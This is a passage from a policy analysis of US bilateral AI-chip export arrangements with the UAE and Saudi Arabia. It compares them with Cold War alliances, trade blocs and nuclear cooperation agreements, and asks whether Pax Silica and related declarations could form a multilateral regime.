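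Victor Cha's *Powerplay* (2010) attributes the difference to control. Cha, a political scientist who worked on Asia in George W. Bush's White House, uses "powerplay" for an unequal alliance designed to give the stronger state as much control as possible over the weaker one's actions. In the early 1950s Washington worried about reckless allies as well as communist attack. Syngman Rhee, South Korea's president, wanted to reunify Korea by force, and Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan wanted to retake mainland China. Either could have pulled the United States into a war. American commanders therefore kept operational control of South Korean troops, and in 1954 Chiang's government accepted that it would use force only by joint agreement with Washington, except in emergency self-defence.

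An essay for the Rising Powers Initiative calls this strategy "tight bilateralism" and attributes the alliances' long life to it. Other scholars doubt that control was the main motive. Christopher Hemmer and Peter Katzenstein argued in 2002 that American officials saw Europeans as members of their own community and Asians as outsiders, and so trusted only the Europeans with a shared alliance. South Korea also did not want to ally with Japan, its former colonial ruler. Cha's theory is still useful here because it shows what Washington gained from separate treaties, even if it also had other reasons for choosing them.

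The Gulf deals gave Washington some of the same advantages. American officials wanted G42 to drop its Chinese suppliers, and G42 faced them without Saudi or Qatari support. If the Gulf states had negotiated as a group, they could have offered their combined capital and energy, and refused American demands together. But American control is weaker in the Gulf than it was in Cold War Asia. Rhee had no other protector to turn to, whereas the UAE still trades heavily with China and uses Chinese technology outside its AI sector.

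Separate deals can also be quick. BIS wrote the July 2026 rule for the UAE without consulting the public or other governments. Secrecy helps both sides make concessions, since a partner can give up Chinese equipment without announcing it to Beijing, and Washington can offer generous terms without publicizing them. The terms can also be tailored to each partner, whereas a single rule about removing Chinese equipment would have required much of G42 and almost nothing of the newer Humain.

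### What separate deals cost later

Uneven rules inconvenience companies that operate in several countries, but their main danger is that customers can choose among them. If Abu Dhabi turns away a Chinese developer and another country does not, the developer rents chips in the other country. Abu Dhabi loses the business and has a reason to ask for looser terms, and the United States gains no security.

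BIS responded to this problem in November 2026 with a remote-access rule that covers data centres everywhere. The AI Diffusion Rule had also applied worldwide. Washington can therefore write common rules without negotiating them, at least while it controls the supply of chips. Such rules leave fewer gaps than a set of bilateral deals, but the other countries have no say in them and take on no obligations to each other. The rules can also disappear when American policy changes, as the Diffusion Rule's quotas did within four months.

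Secrecy has a cost of its own, because other countries can't copy terms they have never seen.

### How one concession becomes the next demand

Suppose, using invented numbers, that access to American chips is worth 10 to each of two partners and the Chinese alternative is worth 4. Each partner should accept American conditions that reduce its benefit by up to 6, since it would still be at least as well off as with China. Now suppose Washington is in a hurry and asks the first partner for conditions that reduce its benefit by only 1. The second partner sees this and demands the same terms.

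| Outcome | First partner's cost | Second partner's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington gets the most it can from both | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Only the first partner gets a discount | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| The discount spreads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Washington loses 5 units of commitments when it grants the first discount and another 5 when a second partner gets the same discount. If more partners are waiting, the loss grows with each one.

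The second partner's position is weaker than it looks, however. If Washington insisted on conditions that reduced the deal's value to the partner by 5, the partner would be left with 5, which is still better than the 4 it could get from China. On these numbers, Washington should not believe a threat to walk away. The first deal helps the partner because it shows how little Washington was willing to accept, and because a government may refuse stricter conditions than its neighbour's out of pride. Washington could still insist on stricter conditions if it had a convincing reason for treating the first partner as special, such as help in a war.

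A promise of equal terms gives Washington a stronger reason to refuse concessions. Suppose the first partner had agreed to commitments worth 6 to Washington, on condition that nobody else in the region would get a better deal. If Washington then accepted 5 less from the second partner, it would lose 10, because the first could ask for the same reduction. The second partner would know in advance that Washington had this reason to refuse. A common rule works in much the same way. But if Washington gives in anyway, the concession spreads to partners that had already accepted the strict terms.

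Separate bargaining can also lead a partner to accept stricter conditions. If the second partner fears losing its engineers and investors to a neighbour that already has American chips, the Chinese alternative might be worth only 2 to it, and it would accept conditions with a burden of up to 8. Whether the first deal makes the next one stricter or looser depends on whether the partner's fear of being left behind outweighs its expectation of easier terms.

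### Building blocks or stumbling blocks?

Economists have argued about a similar problem in trade for more than thirty years. In 1991 Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether trade agreements among a few countries were "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" to global free trade. He feared they were stumbling blocks. A company that can sell to a partner country without paying tariffs has an advantage over its foreign competitors. It would lose that advantage if the tariff fell for everyone, so it has a reason to lobby against a wider agreement. He also warned that overlapping deals would leave exporters with a "spaghetti bowl" of different rules.

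Richard Baldwin's 1993 "domino theory" of trade blocs is more hopeful. When some countries form a bloc, exporters in countries outside it lose sales and press their own governments to join. Each new member increases the losses from staying out, so a small agreement can grow into a large one without anyone planning it.

Later studies found evidence for both. Nuno Limão (2006) found that in the Uruguay Round, the world trade negotiations that ended in 1994, the United States cut tariffs less on goods that it already imported from partners under preferential deals, as Bhagwati's argument would predict. But Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas (2008) studied ten Latin American countries from 1990 to 2001 and found that a country that cut tariffs for its partners tended to cut them for outsiders afterwards. This did not happen in customs unions, whose members set their external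 tariffs together. The effect of a bilateral deal seems to depend on its design and on who profits from keeping it exclusive.

Both mechanisms could operate in the chip deals. G42 can buy chips without a licence while Humain can't, so G42 would lose an advantage if BIS extended the exemption to the whole Gulf. Other governments have good reason to want the UAE's status. But the countries Baldwin described as dominoes joined a group whose members had made commitments to one another. A state that wins the same chip terms as the UAE makes a separate agreement with Washington and takes on no obligations to the UAE, so the number of deals could grow for years without producing a common rule.

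Trade deals were also subject to common rules from the start. Each member of the world trading system must normally charge all other members the same tariffs, and may make an exception for a free trade agreement only if it covers nearly all the trade between the partners. No such rule limits what the United States can offer or demand in a chip deal. Nuclear cooperation is a closer comparison because the supplier is also trying to stop a useful technology from becoming a weapon.

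### The bargain of 2009

Before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country, its government must usually sign a 123 agreement, named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* lists the standard terms, which require the partner to get American approval before it enriches or reprocesses material covered by the agreement. Enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel, can both produce material for power stations or bombs.

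The UAE accepted much more than this. It signed a first version on 15 January 2009, but the two governments reopened the text to add an explicit ban. Article 7 of the final version forbids the UAE to have any enrichment or reprocessing plant on its territory, whoever supplies the equipment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), which reproduces the text and President Obama's message to Congress, describes this as the first such obligation in an American agreement of this type. The ban probably required little change from the UAE, which had already declared in 2008 that it would buy its fuel abroad, but it took away the freedom to reverse that policy.

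In return, the UAE could receive American reactors, equipment and low-enriched fuel for 30 years. The United States promised to try to ensure a reliable fuel supply, and it promised not to withhold its consent to gain commercial advantage. It also confirmed that the UAE's terms would be "no less favorable" than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. The 1981 American agreement with Egypt had a similar clause.

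This clause is weaker than a guarantee. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks about "the possibility of amending" its own agreement, but any change needs American consent. The United States need only share those details as far as its laws and its agreement with the neighbour allow, so a confidential side letter could keep the UAE from learning what the neighbour received.

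The enforcement terms are stricter than any published for the chips. If the UAE broke the ban, the United States could stop cooperating, end the agreement with 90 days' notice and demand the return of the equipment and material it had supplied, paying the market price for them. The main controls would continue after the agreement ended, for as long as the material or equipment stayed in the country and remained usable. G42, by contrast, would keep its chips if BIS ended its approval.

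### How far the UAE's terms spread

The Obama administration told Congress that the agreement could be "a model for other countries in the region". This hope had some basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* quotes a 2008 memorandum in which Saudi Arabia said it intended to rely on the international fuel market instead of enrichment. Arms Control Today reported in 2009 that Bahrain had made a similar preliminary pledge. But the Saudi memorandum was not binding, and the kingdom never accepted a binding commitment like the UAE's.

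People in Washington began to call the UAE's terms the "gold standard", usually meaning the ban together with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives international inspectors wider access. At a 2014 hearing, U.S. senators were still asking whether to demand a complete ban from every partner. Taiwan accepted one that year, but Vietnam made only a non-binding statement. *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026) reports that only two of the 26 American agreements then in force met the standard, those with the UAE and Taiwan. *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the UAE is the only state in its region under such a ban, and that Egypt, Türkiye and Jordan resisted one.

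The UAE had little to lose from the ban, but Saudi Arabia wanted to develop its own fuel industry, and its crown prince had said publicly that the kingdom would seek a nuclear weapon if Iran obtained one. Negotiations lasted more than a decade. The agreement, announced on 22 July in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), does not contain the ban.

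The agreement would allow enrichment only after the United States and Saudi Arabia complete a two-year joint study and then agree in writing, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal. Enrichment would begin at no more than 5 percent, the level for ordinary reactor fuel, and could rise to 20 percent after another study. The United States has never given enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons. The agreement does not oblige it to do so, but sets out how it could. Two side letters are confidential, and the Association says one reportedly covers Saudi Arabia's promises to favour American suppliers.

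The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. Congress could stop it only by passing a resolution that survived a presidential veto, and Menton expected the agreement to take effect. Arms Control Today's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* reports that President Trump had meanwhile said the agreement depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. That condition is not in the signed text. Another weakness of a deal between two governments is therefore that one leader can try to change the terms after both have signed.

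The Saudi terms give the UAE grounds to use its equal-terms clause. FDD (2026) predicts that Turkey and Egypt, and possibly Qatar and Oman, will make demands like Saudi Arabia's. These are forecasts by critics of the deal, and a country that can buy fuel more cheaply has less financial reason to build an enrichment plant. There is firmer evidence that American policy was loosening elsewhere. In November 2025 Trump dropped the long-standing American objection to enrichment by South Korea, although the United States does not plan to supply South Korea with the technology.

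The theory that concessions spread only partly fits the nuclear case. Washington's strict first deal with the UAE did not set the terms for the region, because Saudi Arabia valued enrichment more and bargained harder. But the UAE's terms held for 17 years, and in that time the United States did not sign a looser deal with Saudi Arabia. The equal-terms clause may have contributed by discouraging concessions to Riyadh. Congress's support for strict terms probably mattered at least as much.

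Saudi Arabia could also argue, as Gulf chip buyers do, that it had the option of buying from China. Russia and China usually ask for fewer assurances than the United States. But Menton points out that neither has shown much interest in selling enrichment technology, and both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 states that follow common but non-binding export guidelines. Those guidelines discourage the sale of enrichment technology and normally require the buyer to have the Additional Protocol. A buyer's threat to change suppliers is more convincing when the suppliers have no common rules, as with AI chips.

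### The inspectors who were already there

An existing organisation could check the 2009 agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, had a safeguards agreement with the UAE in force since October 2003. The UAE had signed it as a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept such inspections. The United States then used its bargaining power to extend the inspections, requiring the UAE to give up an exemption for countries with little nuclear material and bring the Additional Protocol into force before American exports could begin.

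The United States would gain the right to examine designs, demand records and send its own inspectors only if the IAEA stopped applying its safeguards, and only until the agency could resume its work. The bilateral deal thus strengthened the UAE's commitments to an international system.

The Saudi agreement weakens that system but still relies on it. Saudi Arabia accepts additional inspections at sites where it cooperates with the United States, instead of the Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association reads the text as giving inspectors no clear right to visit an undeclared site elsewhere in the country. The IAEA would still carry out the additional inspections, and its board must approve the arrangement before cooperation starts.

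The chip deals have no comparable inspectorate beneath them:

| | Nuclear agreement, 2009 | Chip arrangements with the UAE, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | No enrichment or reprocessing in the UAE | Limits on who may receive chips and on large Chinese remote users |
| Who inspects | The IAEA, with the United States in reserve | BIS officers, company auditors and G42 itself |
| Duty to admit inspectors | In a binding treaty | None in the July 2026 rule |
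| After a serious breach | The United States can demand its equipment back | BIS can stop further exports |
| Equal treatment | Right to consultations if a neighbour gets better terms | None published |
| Duration | 30 years | G42's approval ends in April 2027 unless BIS extends it |

An independent inspectorate would give other governments information that they can't get from a private arrangement between Washington and Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia can't check whether G42 follows its security rules, and has little reason to accept strict inspections if it suspects that its neighbour's are lax. A state might also admit international inspectors but refuse American ones, whom it could suspect of spying for American companies. Inspections would be technically harder than the IAEA's in one respect, because inspectors would need to learn who was using the chips and for what, as well as how many there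 were.

The first bilateral nuclear deals also predated the international inspectorate, the IAEA. The United States started signing nuclear cooperation agreements in 1955, two years before the agency was founded, and wrote its own inspection rights into them. From the early 1960s it transferred many of those inspections to the agency, partner by partner, beginning with Japan. The agreements already required partners to admit inspectors, so the governments mainly had to change who carried out the inspections. The July 2026 chip rule created no duty for the UAE to admit inspectors, so it provides no inspections to transfer in this way.

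## Are the deals growing into a multilateral regime or taking its place?

So far the chip deals have led to Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains with shared aims but no common rules on chips. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. Its members have published a joint declaration and admitted new states quickly, but they have no specific duties to one another, no shared inspectors and no way for China to take part. Governments are working on AI model safety in other forums, which have almost no formal connection with the chip deals.

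### Five signs of a regime in the making

A multilateral regime has common rules that bind many states towards one another, usually with shared institutions to monitor them. Separate deals can grow into one by stages, as American nuclear agreements did when the IAEA gradually took over their inspections. If the chip deals were going the same way, five things should start to appear:

1. Common published terms. A government can read in advance what it must do to get chips, and similar buyers face similar conditions.
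2. Obligations among the partners. If a data centre in Qatar rented chips to a barred customer, Japan or India could demand an explanation, as well as the United States.
3. Shared verification. Inspectors answer to the whole group, or at least every member can read their reports.
4. Open accession. Any state that meets written conditions can join, whether or not Washington has a reason to reward it.
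5. A path for China. Chinese authorities can join, or they can adopt matching rules at home and show that they apply them.

China's participation matters because it makes its own AI chips and publishes strong open models. A regime without China could restrain its members' developers while leaving a large share of the world's AI industry unrestrained.

### Pax Silica's first year

Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) dates the initiative to 12 December 2025, when Jacob Helberg of the State Department signed a declaration with representatives of Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

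The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Its wording commits the signatories to little. They "encourage", "seek" and "intend" cooperation, and they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. On security, they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", so each state keeps its own rules. They also call trustworthy AI systems essential to their security but do not promise to test any.

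The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the promise of access as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule and noted in March that it had no licensing requirements yet. The declaration itself contained none, but signing it did not exempt anyone from American export rules.

Pax Silica grew fast, reaching 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Ten of them joined around a summit in Washington in late June, MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports. The European Commission signed for the EU, as it announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The members in June included Argentina, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

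Saudi Arabia was not on that list, although Humain had been authorised to buy as many chips as G42. Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, had only guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which MLex summarises as a commitment to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI. The State Department also announced practical projects, including "Pax Pass", a platform to speed up the movement of valuable AI supplies between partners, according to IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

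The money behind Pax Silica is modest. In March the department said it planned to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full $250 million would be less than 1 percent of the $30 billion that Reuters reported for the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE.

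### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, at a retreat that Helberg convened, ten of the members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) described the declaration as an effort to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

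The declaration covers far more than chips. Its "sensitive technologies" include software, materials and technical knowledge, and the parts and methods needed to make them, according to ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. Its "critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems, communications and digital platforms. Helberg told the Financial Times that chip designs, chipmaking machines and the ports that ship chips may all be in different countries. In Helberg's view, the important step was the signatories' agreement to treat the security of all these as a shared responsibility.

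The signatories proposed five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of advanced AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure industrial hubs
- technology security and resilience

The last of these is the natural place to discuss diversion and remote access. None of the five is devoted to AI model safety, and the published accounts of the declaration mention no duty to test models or report accidents.

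The declaration does not bind its signatories to common export controls. According to ifeng, it sets out principles and a way of working but has no shared list of controlled technologies or joint legal limits on exports to China. Governments therefore did not have to change any law to sign it.

Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, but some EU members worried that the US rules were too broad and might limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times still listed only the original ten, and there is no public confirmation that the Europeans signed. The Dutch signature would matter most because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

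China's foreign ministry objected the next day, saying that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should build closed, exclusive circles around it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and make the members' own companies lose customers.

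The declaration's passages on economic coercion and "non-market practices" are almost certainly aimed at China, though they don't name it. Helberg had been more explicit in an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve Pax Silica Through AI*. He said that if partners aligned their policies, they could "basically block" the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, by denying it ports and transport routes.

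### How Pax Silica does on the tests

| Test | Result in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common published terms | Partly met | Members sign the same public declaration, but each chip buyer has its own, mostly secret conditions |
| Obligations among the partners | Failed | The shared aims are too general for one partner to hold another to them |
| Shared verification | Failed | Companies and American officials do the checking; a joint cargo system is only a proposal |
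| Open accession | Partly met | Membership more than tripled in eight months, but there are no published conditions for joining |
| A path for China | Failed | Pax Silica offers none, and US–China talks have produced no common rules on chips |

The San Francisco Declaration gives its signatories a reason to talk to one another as well as to Washington. If Singapore learned that a company it had barred was renting computing power in Abu Dhabi, it could raise the matter in the working group on technology security. But the UAE would have no obligation to investigate or reply, because the signatories haven't agreed which customers to bar or what a government should do about them.

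A proposed system for checking cargo is the nearest thing to shared verification. In August the State Department invited bids to build a "Silicon Highway", starting in Panama, with up to $50 million available for a single award. The system would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, use AI to identify risky shipments and let trusted ones through faster. Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed winner or start date by mid-November.

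If several members adopted the system, their customs officers could notice that a container of servers had gone to the wrong port, which would help counter diversion. The system would not show who used the servers after they arrived, and the United States would be paying for it and choosing who built it.

Pax Silica most resembles an open regime in how it has grown, since a club meant only for America's closest allies would probably not have admitted Kazakhstan. But the declaration contains no procedure for joining, and in August Washington was considering a condition that would have excluded some states. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a draft letter warning the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement that they would be excluded from the American coalition if they also joined China's. The Jerusalem Post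 noted that Kazakhstan had already joined both.

China's exclusion is harder to fix because the chip deals' security commitments exist largely to keep chips and models out of Chinese hands, so China can't sensibly be asked to sign them. It could more reasonably be asked to accept AI safety obligations. A Chinese laboratory could, as readily as an American one, test whether its models help people make biological weapons, and each government would benefit if the other's laboratories ran such tests. But the deals contain no published safety terms, so they include little that China could match.

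### Members without chips, and chips without membership

BIS decides who gets chips separately from Pax Silica and has not tied its decisions to membership. Pax Silica therefore does not require states to accept common rules in return for chips, as a group that controlled their supply could.

Singapore is the clearest example of a country that joined without gaining easier access to chips. A founding member, it signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Four days later BIS began to require licences for chip exports there, and Nvidia then stopped server shipments. Qatar signed both declarations, but its buyers still need licences. India's buyers don't need them, but they didn't before India joined either.

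Saudi Arabia received its first authorisation in November 2025, a month before Pax Silica existed. The UAE gained its exemption after joining, but that was six months later, and by then it had helped the United States in a war.

BIS may have had good reasons for each decision, since smugglers can operate in a friendly country. But a government deciding whether to accept stricter common rules would see that membership had not protected Singapore and that Saudi Arabia had managed without being a member.

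### What exists outside Pax Silica

A regime that covered both chips and AI safety would need the states that supply the chips, agreed standards for testing models, inspectors whom rivals could accept, and eventually both the United States and China. Parts of this exist, in separate places:

| Forum | Who takes part | Main subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Supply chains and technology security | Leads it | Outside |
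| UN panel and dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | Evidence and debate on non-military AI | Voted against the panel's line-up | Takes part |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Testing, incident reports and accountability | Not a signatory, though American companies are | Not a signatory |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Open-source cooperation, access and safety | Outside | Host |
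| US–China talks | The two governments | AI incidents and possible "guardrails" | Takes part | Takes part |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Almost any state can speak at the Dialogue, which no chip deal offers. But the panel summarises research without prescribing policy, and neither body can inspect data centres or withhold chips. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries that voted against the appointments.

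The United States and China once both supported the AI summits. They signed the declaration of the first one, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, as did the UAE and Saudi Arabia. That declaration recognised serious risks from advanced models but set no rules. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, signed on 9 November 2026, has fewer signatories and is much more specific.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as reproduced by the Government of the Netherlands, commits its signatories to build a common framework for evaluating the most capable models. The framework would cover misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of human control over an AI system. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down their models, including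 during training, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration provides no penalties and does not mention chips.

China's rival to Pax Silica is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, along with a thirteen-point action plan on AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls it the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI, with aims that include open-source cooperation and making AI safe and widely accessible. WAICO has a formal founding agreement and a headquarters, which Pax Silica lacks, but its members' obligations are less clear.

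The United States and China are also talking directly. In September 2026 Washington announced a dialogue on AI with Beijing and a channel for discussing AI incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. The two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration there on 19 November. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) lists its four points, which cover UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risks but not AI. BIS's limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies also took effect on 19 November.

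### The same states in separate rooms

Several governments belong to more than one of these groups. Britain and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November and the San Francisco Declaration six days later. Finland, the Netherlands and Norway also signed in Paris and belong to Pax Silica. Bahrain was the only Gulf state to sign in Paris, though the UAE and Qatar signed in San Francisco.

The declarations make no connection between the two efforts. The Paris text mentions earlier efforts, including companies' 2024 safety commitments in Seoul and a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, but not Pax Silica. The *Pax Silica Declaration* mentions no international process on AI safety.

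Companies provide a more practical link. Microsoft and OpenAI both signed in Paris, and both are approved entities in the UAE. If OpenAI, one of the main users of the Abu Dhabi campus, trains a model at Stargate UAE, its Paris promises on testing and shutdown should apply there too. G42, which is building the campus, had signed the Seoul commitments but was not among the nine companies that signed in Paris, so the Paris promises do not cover it.

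### The case for a first step

Supporters of the deals can argue that monitoring is the hardest part of any AI agreement and that the deals are already creating it. Data centres need to know their customers and track their computing use to follow the November rule on remote access. The same records would show if someone had trained a very large model. A government that had collected such records for several years for security reasons would find a duty to report large training runs less intrusive and cheaper to meet.

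G42 has presented its planned monitoring system as a project for Pax Silica. If the system worked and data centres in Qatar, Singapore and India adopted it, the members could agree to give some of the data to a joint office. The office could begin with chip locations, the least sensitive data, and add information on large users later. As in the nuclear case, the partners would first have to accept a duty to admit inspectors, which the UAE has not done in any published chip agreement.

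Compatible laws would also make a multilateral regime easier to build, because governments with similar rules at home can turn them into a treaty with few changes. Malaysia and the UAE have already promised to bring some of their rules closer to American ones, and the San Francisco Declaration adds shared definitions of what needs protection. But most of the alignment is with rules that Washington writes alone. If BIS rewrites a rule, its partners may have to choose between following it and letting their own rules diverge.

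The strongest reason for optimism is the group's membership. American companies design the leading AI chips, Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment for producing them, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory. If these countries agreed that any very large buyer must have its models tested, a buyer could not avoid the test by going to another member, and each member's companies would face the same duty. That would answer G42's complaint that strict conditions send customers to less demanding competitors, at least where those competitors were inside the group.

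Pax Silica could adopt the testing methods of an existing network of government AI safety institutes instead of inventing its own or waiting for a new agency. Six of the ten San Francisco signatories (Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) founded the network in 2024 with Canada, France, Kenya and the EU. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the Paris Declaration names it as a way to make test results comparable.

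Chatham House, which doubts that American control over chips will last, argues that export controls need a shared architecture. Helberg's point about designs, machines and ports leads to much the same conclusion. The United States can't watch every link of the chain by itself, and other governments are more likely to help enforce rules they helped write. If that is right, common rules serve Washington's own interests, which are usually a better basis for an agreement than goodwill. The same reasoning also counts against the existing deals, which depend mainly on American bargaining power.

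### The case for a substitute

The opposite argument is that the United States has already given away the best incentive it had for joining a regime, which was access to chips. G42 has had that access since July 2026. If Pax Silica proposed joint inspections next year, the UAE would be asked to give up some freedom in exchange for chips it could already get. The United States could threaten to withdraw the exemption, but taking away a favour causes more resentment than withholding one, and American companies would side with the UAE.

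This loss is smaller than it looks. G42, the biggest Emirati buyer, needs its approval renewed in April 2027, so it still has something to gain. Most members also never received a special deal on chips. Countries like Japan and India could import chips freely anyway, so for them the attraction of common rules would be security and influence over the rules.

A second danger is that exclusion deepens the division into rival blocs. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) describes Pax Silica and WAICO as two competing world orders, and protesters marched against Pax Silica in Manila in August. A state that had to choose a side would probably adopt that side's technical standards, buy its equipment and share information only with its partners. A later agreement between the blocs would then have to reconcile two systems. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*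 (Qi and Yin, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted observers who thought the draft letter might split the world's AI industry, though it presented China's own initiatives as entirely open.

Some supporters of Pax Silica share the worry. The political scientist Ian Bremmer called the initiative "good" and "overdue" in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances* (2026) but doubted that Washington should force countries to choose. Many governments already feared depending too much on the United States, and he questioned whether they would want to bet on Trump policies that might not last.

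The UAE seems to have the same concern. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios at the June summit that the country wanted "strategic autonomy" through cooperation with trusted partners (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). That goal is compatible with joining an American-led group, but less compatible with a promise never to join a Chinese-led one.

But the deals did not create the division by themselves. China proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica began, although IAPP describes the organisation as an apparent response to it. Beijing already wanted a leading role in AI governance, and American pressure may have made its offer more attractive to states that felt shut out.

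Critics can also argue that the chip licences, cargo systems and five working groups involved in these deals leave officials less time to negotiate safety rules. November's events only partly support this. The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration but not the Paris one, while Britain and Japan signed both within a week. A shortage of diplomats can't explain why the government with the largest AI industry did not sign the Paris declaration. More likely, the Trump administration did not want the commitments.

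The AI Opportunity Statement may harm a safety regime more than the workload does. American officials have asked 35 governments to favour growth over strict regulation, so they would find it awkward to ask the same governments for compulsory tests. The two requests do not contradict each other outright, because a short test for a few very powerful models is hardly strict regulation. But a government that disliked the tests could quote the statement in its defence.

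### Which argument fits the evidence better?

The deals could still be a first step toward a multilateral regime on chip security. The members share an interest in preventing diversion, have begun to describe what they want to protect in the same terms, and have a working group in which to write common conditions. Those conditions would leave China out, so the regime would cover partners rather than the whole world, but it would pass the first four tests.

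On AI safety, there is little sign that the bilateral deals are a first step toward a multilateral regime. They are not quite a substitute for one either, because without the Gulf deals the Trump administration would more likely have kept the old licensing system, or relaxed it in some other way, than negotiated a multilateral agreement. It opposed the UN panel's line-up and did not sign the Paris Declaration. The main drawback of the deals is that a future president who wants safety rules will have fewer chips left to offer in return.

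The technology security group could show, with very little effort, whether Pax Silica is moving toward shared rules or separate deals. It could publish one set of conditions for large data centres, covering customer checks, inspections and perhaps notice of very large training runs, and BIS could apply them to G42 when its approval comes up for renewal in April. Qatar and Saudi Arabia would then know how to get the same treatment. If BIS instead renews G42's approval on private terms, other governments will have more reason to seek private deals.
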